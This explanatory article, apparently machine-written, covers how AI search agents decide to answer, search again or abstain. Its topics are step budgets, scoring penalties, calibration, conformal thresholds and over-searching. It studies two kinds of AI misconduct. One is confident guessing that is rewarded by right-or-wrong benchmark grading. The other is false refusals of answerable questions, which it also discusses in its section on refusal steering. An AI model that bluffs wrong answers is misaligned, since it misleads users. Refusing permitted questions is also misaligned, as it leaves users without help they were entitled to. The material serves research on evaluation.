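# Abstention by AI agents: step limits, false refusals and the reporting of questions that cannot be answered

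## How an agent comes to answer, search again or abstain

A language model is a program that continues text, and it can write a fluent answer to almost any question whether or not it has the facts. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a search engine, and reads what they return until it gives a final answer. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, counts the steps and can end the run. The harness usually sets an iteration budget, a limit on the number of steps or tool calls the agent may take on one question.

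At every step the agent can answer, search again, or abstain (end the run by saying that no answer can be given). Most research on abstention concerns models that reply once, without tools. Much of the vocabulary comes from that research, and some of the terms fit agents badly.

### One run, with the page and without it

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out a pattern that many later agents follow. The model alternates between thoughts, which are reasoning in plain language, and actions, which are tool calls. The harness runs each call and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next thought. Thoughts change nothing outside the model, which uses them to split up the question, pull facts out of results and choose the next query. The model had three commands for Wikipedia. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page or, if no page had that title, a list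 of similar titles. "Lookup" returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, and "finish" ended the run with an answer.

The researchers wrote several runs by hand to show the model the format. In one of them, the agent has to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. This takes two steps, because the agent has to identify the area before it can look for the elevation.

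1. The agent plans to find the area first and searches for "Colorado orogeny". The opening of the article does not mention an eastern sector.
2. It looks up "eastern sector" on that page and learns that the sector extends into the High Plains.
3. It searches for "High Plains" and gets a page saying that the name covers two distinct regions.
4. It searches for "High Plains (United States)" and reads that the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
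5. It finishes with that range as its answer.

Suppose Wikipedia had no article on the High Plains. The run would begin in the same way, but the third call would return "could not find" and some similar titles. The agent would then have identified the fact it lacks and would have several options. It could try a related article, such as the one on the Great Plains, which include the High Plains. This sometimes works. In another of the handwritten runs, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" fails, and the agent picks the film it needs from the suggested titles. In the High Plains case, the agent could also give a figure from memory, which may be right. It could present the elevation of the whole Great Plains as that of the High Plains, which would be wrong. Or it could abstain. The pattern has no separate command for this, so the agent would have to finish with a statement that it found no answer.

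Yao and colleagues classified 50 wrong runs by Google's PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages. In 23% of them, the search returned nothing, or nothing useful, and the model did not recover. Another 47% failed through bad reasoning, which included runs where the model kept repeating the same thought and the same tool call.

Many search tools return results even when they find nothing relevant. They rank passages by how well they match the query and return the best few, however poor these are. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested this by removing the articles that answered 557 questions from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, after checking that no other highly ranked passage contained the answers. The ordinary version of the tool still returned the usual number of passages for each query. None held the answer, so a correct reply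 could come only from the model's memory.

### Why no answer comes

A question is unanswerable when the agent's sources and tools yield no correct answer. This can happen for several reasons, which become clear at different points in a run. The questions about the World Cup, tigers and Georgia in the table below come from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), whose test set, OverSearchQA, has one category for each. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the broken tool as one of eight scenarios in which an agent should abstain.

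| Reason | Example | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No answer exists yet | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | From the question and today's date |
| The premise is false | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | From the question, if the model knows the subject; otherwise after searching |
| The question is underspecified | "What is the capital of Georgia?" (the country or the US state) | Usually from the question |
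| The sources lack the answer | The elevation of the High Plains, with the article missing | Only after searching |
| A tool is broken | The only tool that can check the fact returns an error on every call | Only after calling it |
| The budget ran out, though the question is answerable | The High Plains run with a budget of three calls | From the step count, never from the question |

Some cases are less clear than these examples. A question about an unsolved problem in mathematics looks like the World Cup question, but the agent should still search, because someone may have solved the problem since the model's training ended. False premises can also be hard to spot. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for the opening date of the first Disney resort in Georgia. No such resort exists, but an agent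 may have to consult its documents to find that out.

There is also some disagreement about whether a false premise makes a question unanswerable. *CREPE* (2022), which found false presuppositions in 25% of questions from online forums, argues that one can answer such a question by identifying and correcting the mistake. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, count a reply that points out the unanswerable part of a question as an abstention. On either view, "Tigers do not lay eggs" is a good reply to a question that assumes they do. Evaluators have to decide beforehand whether to label such a reply an answer or an abstention, or the same behaviour will raise different scores in different tests.

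When a question is underspecified, whether an agent should ask or abstain depends partly on whether the user can supply the missing information. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) describes a legal assistant that is asked "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" It retrieves the right clause, which requires two years of continuous service, and replies yes, but the user has worked there for only fourteen months. The assistant should have asked about length of service, which the user could have told it at once. It could learn that it needed this fact only by reading the clause. If the sources contained nothing on redundancy pay, asking the user would not help, and abstention would be the honest reply.

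Whether the sources lack an answer depends on which sources the agent has. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), annotators went through 800 questions marked unanswerable and set apart those that were valid but came with a document that did not answer them. One asked for the DVD release date of the second season of *This Is Us*. The accompanying Wikipedia article on that season did not give the date, September 11, 2018, but it was available elsewhere. A missing answer is the hardest reason for an agent to establish, because the agent sees only that its searches found nothing, and a badly worded query produces the same result.

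A broken tool justifies abstention only if nothing can replace it. Liu and colleagues give the example of an email system whose forwarding function fails while reading and sending still work. The agent can get the same result with those two functions and should do so. If the necessary tool was never available, the agent can tell from the list of tools before it makes any call.

A run that stops because it has used up its budget does not prove that the question was unanswerable. With a limit of three calls, the High Plains run would end at the page that names two regions, one search short of the answer. Systems handle such truncated runs differently. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA. In one version of their method, a run that reached the limit ended in a guess from the model's memory. The model reasoned through the question 21 times without searching, and the method returned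 the most common answer. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that instead reviews its evidence once more at the limit. It abstains if key parts of the question still have no support, new results mostly do not help, and the negative findings of successive rounds converge. These conditions justify abstaining better than the step count does, although a series of similar bad queries would also produce negative findings that converge.

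### The four outcomes

To score a run one needs to know whether the question was answerable and what the agent did.

| | The agent answers | The agent abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | Correct answer or wrong answer | False refusal |
| **Unanswerable question** | Wrong answer | Correct abstention |

A false refusal is an abstention on a question that the agent could have answered with its sources and tools. A wrong answer to such a question is grouped with other wrong answers rather than with false refusals, even though the agent was right to think that an answer existed.

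The usual summary figures are answer accuracy and abstention accuracy. Answer accuracy is the share of answerable questions that the agent answers correctly, so it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from false refusals. Suppose that, on the same 100 answerable questions, one agent gives 70 correct answers, 20 wrong answers and 10 false refusals, while another gives 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Both have an answer accuracy of 70%, but the second gives its users 50% more wrong answers. Abstention accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions on which the agent abstains, so an agent that always abstains scores 100%. Neither figure means much without the other, and it helps to report wrong answers separately.

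One case fits the table poorly. In the experiment with the removed articles, a model might correctly answer from memory a question that the sources can't answer. A general assistant could reasonably get credit for that reply, but a system that has to cite its sources would have none to support it.

### Calibration

During a run, the agent does not know which row of the table it is in. At best, it can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If an agent is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, about 40 should be correct if it is well calibrated. If only 30 are correct, its accuracy is 60% and it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

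This matters because current methods typically estimate the model's confidence and abstain when it falls below a threshold, according to *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024). With a threshold of 70%, the overconfident agent would give all 50 of those answers, although well under 70% of them are correct.

Even a well-calibrated agent needs to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. An agent that states 60% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which questions to leave unanswered. A single figure also leaves out the reason for the doubt, so an agent that is 30% confident cannot tell from that figure whether to ask the user, try another source or stop. Wen and colleagues note that confidence is a poor way to model whether a question is answerable at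 all, and Baidya objects that a threshold treats a gap that a user could fill the same as one that nobody can.

### Abstaining and refusing a harmful request

Researchers often use "abstention" for refusals on safety grounds as well. Wen and colleagues define it as any refusal to answer and distinguish three grounds: the question itself, the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values. But a model that refuses a harmful request may be able to answer it. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, use a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock as an example of harm, and a question about the author of an invented novel as an example of missing knowledge. Another search is relevant to the question about the novel, but not to the decision whether to write the tutorial.

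In a transcript, it is easy to confuse a refusal to answer a harmful question with an abstention for lack of information. Peng and colleagues point out that a chatbot for Disney's documents will probably turn away a question about how to commit a financial crime simply because the documents contain nothing on the subject. If a test counted this as safe behaviour, its result would wrongly imply that the chatbot had recognised the question as harmful.

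Different kinds of abstention also overlap inside the model. Itai and colleagues wrote pairs of requests that differed only in the phrase that gives a reason to abstain, such as a real novel and an invented one. They averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) separately for the requests with and without a reason to abstain, and took the difference as a "direction". Adding this direction to the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more, including on requests it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. A direction derived from one kind of abstention also shifted the others. Training a model to refuse harmful requests more often might therefore also make it give up more often on harmless questions, but the experiment did not test training, and its main model is small.

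### Why the agent's case is harder

An agent decides at every step whether to answer, search again or abstain, while a model that replies once decides only once, on fixed information. Small error rates at each step therefore add up. If an agent has a 5% chance of wrongly giving up at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance that it wrongly gives up at some point in seven steps is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The same calculation applies to answering too early.

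Each further step also costs money. Using typical commercial prices, Xie and colleagues count one search call as equal to generating 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and add a charge for everything the model reads. The model has more to read as results accumulate, so an agent cannot simply keep searching until it is sure.

Finally, the evidence changes during the run, and it can either make an answer possible or give the agent a reason not to proceed. The second High Plains search found an answer after the run had reached a dead end. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the user says that a meeting is at 2 pm but the calendar tool returns 3 pm, so the agent needs to ask the user about a task that had looked straightforward. An agent has to notice such a change and then act on it. The researchers tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On tasks where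 the reason to abstain appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures to abstain came after the agent had received the decisive tool result.

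## Guess or abstain: setting the price of a wrong answer

Suppose an agent has finished searching and puts the chance that its answer is right at 30%. Whether it should give the answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. A scoring rule makes this exact. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns r points. If the answer is right with probability p, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than r only if

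p > (L + r) / (1 + L)

When an abstention earns nothing, the threshold is L / (1 + L).

| Loss for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only above | Average value of a 30% guess | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | 0 |

An abstention can also have a value, r. If it passes the question to a librarian who will probably find the answer, r might be 0.5, and with L = 3 the threshold rises from 75% to 87.5%. If it only wastes the user's time, r is negative, and with r = −0.2 and L = 1 the threshold falls from 50% to 40%.

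The probability p has to account for the chance that the question is unanswerable. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the sources contain the answer and, if they do, an 80% chance that the agent has picked the right one. Then p is 48%, so with L = 1 the agent should abstain. Another search might raise p, but it would use more steps.

Multiplying all the points by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the threshold, so scoring rules that look different can be equivalent. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t points for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Dividing these points by 0.15 gives the rule above with L = 5.67, and the threshold is 85%.

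### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. L and r are then both zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame this grading for much of the confident guessing that survives training. Of the ten influential benchmarks they checked, nine graded answers strictly as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors. Search tools do not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has the higher expected score when a search finds nothing convincing.

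OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page announcing the paper, compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model was two points more accurate but made almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts the newer model ahead. With a penalty of one point (L = 1), the newer model scores −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51, both below the 0 scored by a program that always abstains.

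### Stating the price in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. With L = t/(1 − t), the formula gives a threshold of exactly t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, 75% means 3 and 90% means 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for 75%.) Some school and university entrance exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

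*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in *Nature*, shows that stating the rule can change a model's accuracy even when wrong answers carry no penalty. On SimpleQA with no stated rule, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 16.0% and o4-mini 20.6%. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini reached 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower without the rule only because it abstained more.

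Ideally, t would be set so that the penalty matches the real harm of an error, but that harm varies with the question, the application and the user. According to the 2025 paper, a test can use arbitrary or even random targets as long as it states them, since a good model should adapt to any of them. That is enough for a test, but users of a deployed agent rarely attach a confidence target to their questions, as the *Nature* paper acknowledges, so the builder has to choose one for them.

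Another worry is that penalties will produce models that refuse everything. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast quoted by the company's news site, IBM Think, that a model that always says "I don't know" is not very useful either. Under the proposed rule such a model scores zero, and a model that answers only when it is right scores more. But when Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than refusing every question.

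### Whether models follow the stated price

Those four models abstained more as the target rose, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on three sets of science, mathematics and expert-level questions, with penalties for wrong answers ranging from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure, yet the models still answered almost every question.

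The wording of the prompt may explain part of the disagreement. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a confidence target of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line, which told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain", raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the target from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, so a high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model takes the penalty for an error into account. Without the line, some models made inconsistent decisions, such as abstaining at one target but answering the same question at a stricter one. In the worst case, no fixed confidence could explain the model's decisions on 40% of the questions.

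Training can help a model follow confidence targets stated in the prompt. He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to do this in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. However, an agent that is right on 81% of its answers still loses points overall when each error deducts 9.

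The agent can also report an answer with a confidence, and the harness can pass the answer on only if the confidence exceeds the threshold. Wang and colleagues applied this rule to the recorded confidence of their ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets. At penalties of 10 and above, it improved every model's score. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. All ten models still scored below zero because they were overconfident, which let too many wrong answers pass the threshold.

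### An older idea: the reject option

Engineers faced the same choice with machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out when such a machine should reject a character instead of classifying it, and Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the general relation between errors and rejections. The machine computes the probability of each possible character and rejects the case if the highest probability is below a threshold. The threshold depends on the loss from a rejection relative to the loss from an error, both measured against a correct reading. With the points used above, a rejection loses 1 − r and an error loses 1 + L, so the threshold is 1 − (1 − r)/(1 + L), the same formula as before.

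The university lecture slides *Classification Reliability and Reject Option* describe passing a rejected case to another system or a human supervisor, much as an agent can hand over a question. Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. Chow assumed they were known beforehand, as Dalitz notes in a review of confidence measures for classifiers, but a language model's probabilities have to be estimated.

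### Error rate against coverage

Machine-learning researchers now call this selective prediction. They judge a system by its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and by the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold for answering lowers the error rate but also reduces coverage.

In this example, an agent's answers to 100 questions are sorted by confidence. Of the 20 most confident answers, 19 are right. The next four groups of 20 contain 17, 14, 9 and 4 right answers. The table gives the result of answering only the first group, the first two, and so on.

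| Coverage | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 | Score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% | 19 | 18 | 16 | **10** |
| 40% | 36 | 4 | 10% | 36 | 32 | **24** | 0 |
| 60% | 50 | 10 | 17% | 50 | **40** | 20 | −40 |
| 80% | 59 | 21 | 26% | 59 | 38 | −4 | −130 |
| 100% | 63 | 37 | 37% | **63** | 26 | −48 | −270 |

The best coverage falls from 100% to 20% as the penalty for errors grows. With L = 3, the agent should stop at 40% coverage. Its accuracy at 60% coverage would be 83%, above the threshold t of 75%, but it gets only 70% of the third group right, so answering that group loses points. An agent can therefore have an average accuracy above t and still answer questions it should skip.

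The shape of the curve depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An agent that gives every answer the same confidence has a flat curve. Wang and colleagues plot a similar curve, of accuracy against the share of answers discarded, and report the area under it. This area increases with a model's overall accuracy as well as with how well it ranks its answers, so it is a fair measure of ranking only between models of similar accuracy.

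In Moon's results, with confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% applied outside the model, the 12 small models answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions on average, and were right on 71%, 82% and 89% of those. The confidence scores were corrected with the test questions' own labels, which is more help than a deployed system would have.

### Where the probability comes from

The easiest way to get a probability is to ask the agent for one, but agents with search tools tend to give a figure that is too high. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B with and without tools. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, its accuracy rose from 16% without tools to 43% after it was trained to search. But its average confidence on the questions it got wrong in every setting also rose, from 88% to 95%. A code interpreter had the opposite effect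 in mathematics. On one set of problems, confidence in wrong answers fell from 97% to 89%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that running code gives definite feedback, while retrieved text is noisy and makes a model overconfident.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate for all three ways of asking for it. The scores were still useful for ranking, but a builder who wants to use them as probabilities has to recalibrate them by running the agent on questions with known answers, measuring how often it is right at each level of confidence, and replacing the stated figure with the observed one.

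This correction can make a large difference. Moon asked a 7-billion-parameter model, in a fresh chat, whether its own answer was correct, and used the probability it assigned to "correct" as its confidence. With a 75% threshold on this raw confidence, the model lost 0.89 points per question. After recalibration on 100 labelled questions it lost 0.04, with 200 it gained 0.02, and with all 2,540 it gained only 0.04. But the labelled questions have to resemble the ones the model will face. When Moon recalibrated the 12 models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied the result to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the models scored worse at the 75% threshold than if they had always abstained.

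An agent can also answer the same question several times and use the share of runs that agree to judge how far to trust the answer. In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two replies inconsistent. For GPT-5 on SimpleQA, the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of questions, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. That reduction in errors is worth the lost right answers at almost any penalty for a wrong answer. The experiment did not test agents that run searches, and the method may work less well for them because two runs that read the same mistaken web page will agree. A second run also doubles the cost of the search.

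A separate verifier, either a second model or a program that checks the answer against the evidence, could catch some of those cases. How much it helps depends on how often it rejects right answers and approves wrong ones. Suppose an agent is right on 60% of questions, and the verifier approves 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Of 100 answers, it approves 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so an approved answer has an 87% chance of being right. That is enough for L = 3 but too low for L = 9. The verifier also rejects 6 right answers, which become false refusals if the agent abstains on every rejection. Moon's fresh-chat question is a crude verifier, but it used the same model and no documents, so its results are weak evidence about how well a verifier that reads the retrieved passages would work.

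For an agent with tools, the best-supported approach at present is to rank answers by the agent's stated confidence and to use labelled runs of the same agent to convert that confidence into a probability. Repeated runs and verifiers are worth testing against this baseline on the builder's own questions.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods choose the threshold from labelled questions in a way that comes with a guarantee. In one common version, the builder first sets a limit, say 5%, on the share of questions that the agent may answer wrongly. The builder then runs the agent on n labelled questions and takes the lowest threshold for which

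(number answered wrongly + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ 5%

With 200 labelled questions, this allows nine wrong answers, since 10/201 is just under 5%. The chance that the agent answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over the possible sets of labelled questions. This holds even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated, although poor confidence scores make the agent abstain more often.

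The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the agent abstains. An agent that always abstains therefore satisfies it. If the agent answers only 100 of the 200 questions and gets nine wrong, its errors are 4.5% of all questions but 9% of its answers. The guarantee also holds only on average and may fail badly for one topic or one group of users.

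It also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new question is like one drawn at random from the same pool as the labelled ones. A new kind of user, an updated search index or a newer model can break this assumption. Moon's failed transfer from TriviaQA to PopQA shows how much worse a threshold can perform after such a change, though it did not use a conformal method. Builders therefore need fresh labelled questions whenever the system or its use changes.

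### Choosing L for a particular use

An existing agent already behaves as if wrong answers carried some penalty L, even if no one chose it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes how to find this penalty by fitting a curve to how often the model abstains at each level of confidence, then finding the level at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. If that level is 40%, the agent behaves as if L were 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

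A builder can choose L by asking how many correct answers would make up for one wrong answer. The figures below are only illustrations.

In a casual search, such as for the year a film came out, a correct answer saves the user a minute or two and a wrong one wastes about as much time, so L is about 1 and the threshold is 50%. If the agent flags doubtful answers and users take notice, L might be 0.5 and the threshold 33%.

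In legal research, the harm from a wrong answer depends heavily on whether anyone checks it. Suppose a correct answer saves a lawyer one hour, a wrong one that the lawyer catches wastes an hour, and a wrong one that reaches a court filing takes 40 hours to put right. If one wrong answer in five reaches a filing, a wrong answer wastes an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.8 hours, and the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. If only one in twenty does, the average is about 3 hours and the threshold is 75%. If the agent quotes the passage behind each answer, the lawyer can check it quickly, so the agent can answer more questions at the same level of risk.

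A single L may not be enough for a medical record query. If an agent is asked whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, a wrong "yes" may lead to a less suitable antibiotic, while a wrong "no" could kill the patient. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that overstating a lift's capacity is worse than many other mistakes. The builder might set L at 4 for "yes" and 99 for "no", which gives thresholds of 80% and 99%. The second is very hard to verify, because showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such answers are right takes about 300 checked answers without an error. An empty search result also looks the same whether the patient has no allergy or has one that nobody recorded. Without evidence that its "no" answers are reliable enough, the agent should report which entries it found and their dates, and leave a clinician to decide whether the answer is "no".

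## Choosing how many steps to allow

An agent that is not confident enough to answer can search again until its iteration budget runs out. If the budget is small, a run can end one search short of the answer, as the High Plains run did with a limit of three calls. With a larger budget, the agent spends more money on questions that no search can answer and has more chances to find something that only looks like an answer.

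### What the budget counts

A budget can limit turns, tool calls, tokens or money. A turn is one round in which the model writes something and waits for results, and some models send several searches in the same turn. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six open-weight agents in the same harness on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. GLM 5.1 sent an average of 1.87 queries per search turn, while gpt-oss-120b sent one. A limit of 20 search turns would therefore allow GLM 5.1 about 37 searches and gpt-oss-120b 20.

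Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, prefer to count tool calls rather than tokens, because calls limit how much outside information an agent can get, and the number of tokens a task with many steps will need is hard to predict. Tokens still make up most of the cost. In one of their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches and opened 1.4 pages per question, for a total of 9.9 cents. At their price of 0.1 cents per call, the calls cost less than 2 cents, and the rest paid for the text that the model read and wrote.

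The model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, also limits the length of a run. In the runs that Liu and Zhu recorded, search snippets made up 66% to 85% of that text. One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because it overflowed its window, although the harness allowed 128 turns. It is sensible to limit tool calls and to set separate limits on spending and time, which stop the runs that go badly wrong.

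### What another search is worth

A simple example shows how the value of searching falls during a run. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the sources contain the answer. If they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it, whatever the earlier searches returned. Suppose also that a correct answer is worth $1 to the user, an abstention is worth nothing and each search costs 5 cents.

Every failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there at all. After k failures, the probability that the sources contain it is

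0.8 × 0.5ᵏ / (0.8 × 0.5ᵏ + 0.2)

and the next search succeeds with half that probability.

| Search | Chance that the answer is there, before this search | Chance that this search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.400 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.333 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.167 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.100 |
| 6 | 11% | 0.056 |
| 7 | 6% | 0.029 |

The sixth search is worth making, since its chance of success, 0.056, is more than the cost of 0.05, but the seventh is not. A limit of two searches would miss the answer to 25% of the answerable questions, and a limit of six would miss 1.6%. The best limit is not very sensitive to the cost of a search. Halving the cost adds only about one search, because late in the run each failure roughly halves the chance of success.

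Searching too long adds cost, and it can also turn up a false lead. In an example from Xie and colleagues, Kimi-K2 was asked for the coordinates of Atlantis. Without search, it replied that nobody has shown that the city existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a ring-shaped rock formation in Mauritania.

Suppose each search on an unanswerable question has a 5% chance of finding something so convincing that the agent answers. The agent would then correctly abstain on 74% of these questions after 6 searches, but on only 38% after 19. The table below adds this risk to the model and gives the average value per question, where L is again the loss from a wrong answer.

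| Budget | Answerable questions missed | Unanswerable questions with a correct abstention | Value, L = 0 | Value, L = 1 | Value, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 90% | 0.52 | 0.50 | **0.35** |
| 4 | 6% | 81% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 3% | 77% | 0.65 | **0.61** | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 74% | **0.66** | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 0.64 | 0.56 | −0.08 |
| 19 | under 0.1% | 38% | 0.60 | 0.47 | −0.53 |

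When wrong answers do little harm, any budget from four to ten searches does nearly as well as the best one. When they do serious harm, the best budget is two or three searches, and a large one makes the agent worse than having no agent.

A convincing result also deserves less trust the later it comes. In this model, such a result is genuine 98% of the time on the first search, 62% on the sixth and 46% on the seventh, because by then the agent has already answered most of the questions that have answers. An agent should therefore check a late result more carefully than an early one.

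### When the searches resemble each other

The model assumes that searches are independent, which is seldom true. An agent that sends the same query twice gets the same passages, so the second failure adds no evidence that the answer is missing. A slightly reworded query may return nearly the same passages.

Suppose the agent has a good approach to half of the answerable questions, with an 80% chance of success per search, and a poor approach to the other half, with a 20% chance. The first search still succeeds half the time. But after six searches the agent has missed 13% of the answerable questions, compared with 1.6% if every search had a 50% chance. If all six have failed, the chance that the question is answerable is 34% instead of 6%, so about one in three abstentions at that point would be a false refusal.

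Real agents look more like this second version. People labelled the documents that contain each answer in BrowseComp-Plus, so Liu and Zhu could see when each agent first retrieved one. Depending on the agent, 29% to 52% of runs had retrieved such a document after five searches. By the 25th search, every agent's share was within 4 to 10 percentage points of its final level. Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and in 48% to 64% of the wrong runs the agent never retrieved a document with the answer.

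More steps would have done little for those runs, because the agents needed different queries. All six agents used the same search engine, yet the share of answer documents they retrieved ranged from 52% to 79%. gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate, sent a near-copy of its previous query on 5.0% of its moves, while GLM 5.1, the most accurate, almost never did. When Liu and Zhu compared agents on the same question, those that repeated themselves more were somewhat less likely to find the answer. It is hard to tell whether repetition causes failure, since an agent that is failing also has more chances to repeat itself.

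They count a query as a repeat if its word overlap with the previous one is at least 85%. A harness could apply the same test and reject repeats. The number of failed searches would then be better evidence that the answer is missing.

### How much agents over-search

Over-searching means continuing to search when further searches no longer improve the result. Xie and colleagues built a test set, OverSearchQA, to measure it, with 594 unanswerable questions and 594 answerable ones. They matched the two halves for meaning and length so that topic and style would not reveal which questions to reject. Of the unanswerable questions, 146 ask for something that nobody knows, 192 have a false premise and 256 are underspecified. A careful reader could reject most of them without searching, because none is a reasonable question whose answer is merely missing from the sources.

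Nine models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions both without search and with up to ten searches, each returning three short Wikipedia passages. With search, average answer accuracy rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and abstention accuracy fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. These are changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. The paper reports them as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the fall in abstention. Its rate dropped from 60.8% without search to 27.5% with it. The other eight models lost 2.5 points on average, though one of them, Kimi-K2, gained half a point. (The nine individual figures without search average 53.6%, slightly below the reported 54.7%.) For most of these models, then, having a search tool reduced abstention only modestly. Their abstention was already poor without search, especially on underspecified questions,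 where it averaged 28% without search and 22% with it.

Xie and colleagues count each search as 500 generated tokens, as before, and each token read as a quarter of a generated token. They then divide the total by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. Search doubled this figure from 382 to 765. The number of wasted searches was small, however. On the questions they handled correctly, six of the models averaged 0.62 searches per question, when 0.36 would have been enough.

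In a separate test, OpenAI's o4-mini used its own search tool with limits from 0 to 19 search turns. Overall accuracy here is the average of answer accuracy and abstention accuracy.

| Limit on search turns | Overall accuracy | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.7% | 6,510 |
| 11 | 60.8% | 7,666 |
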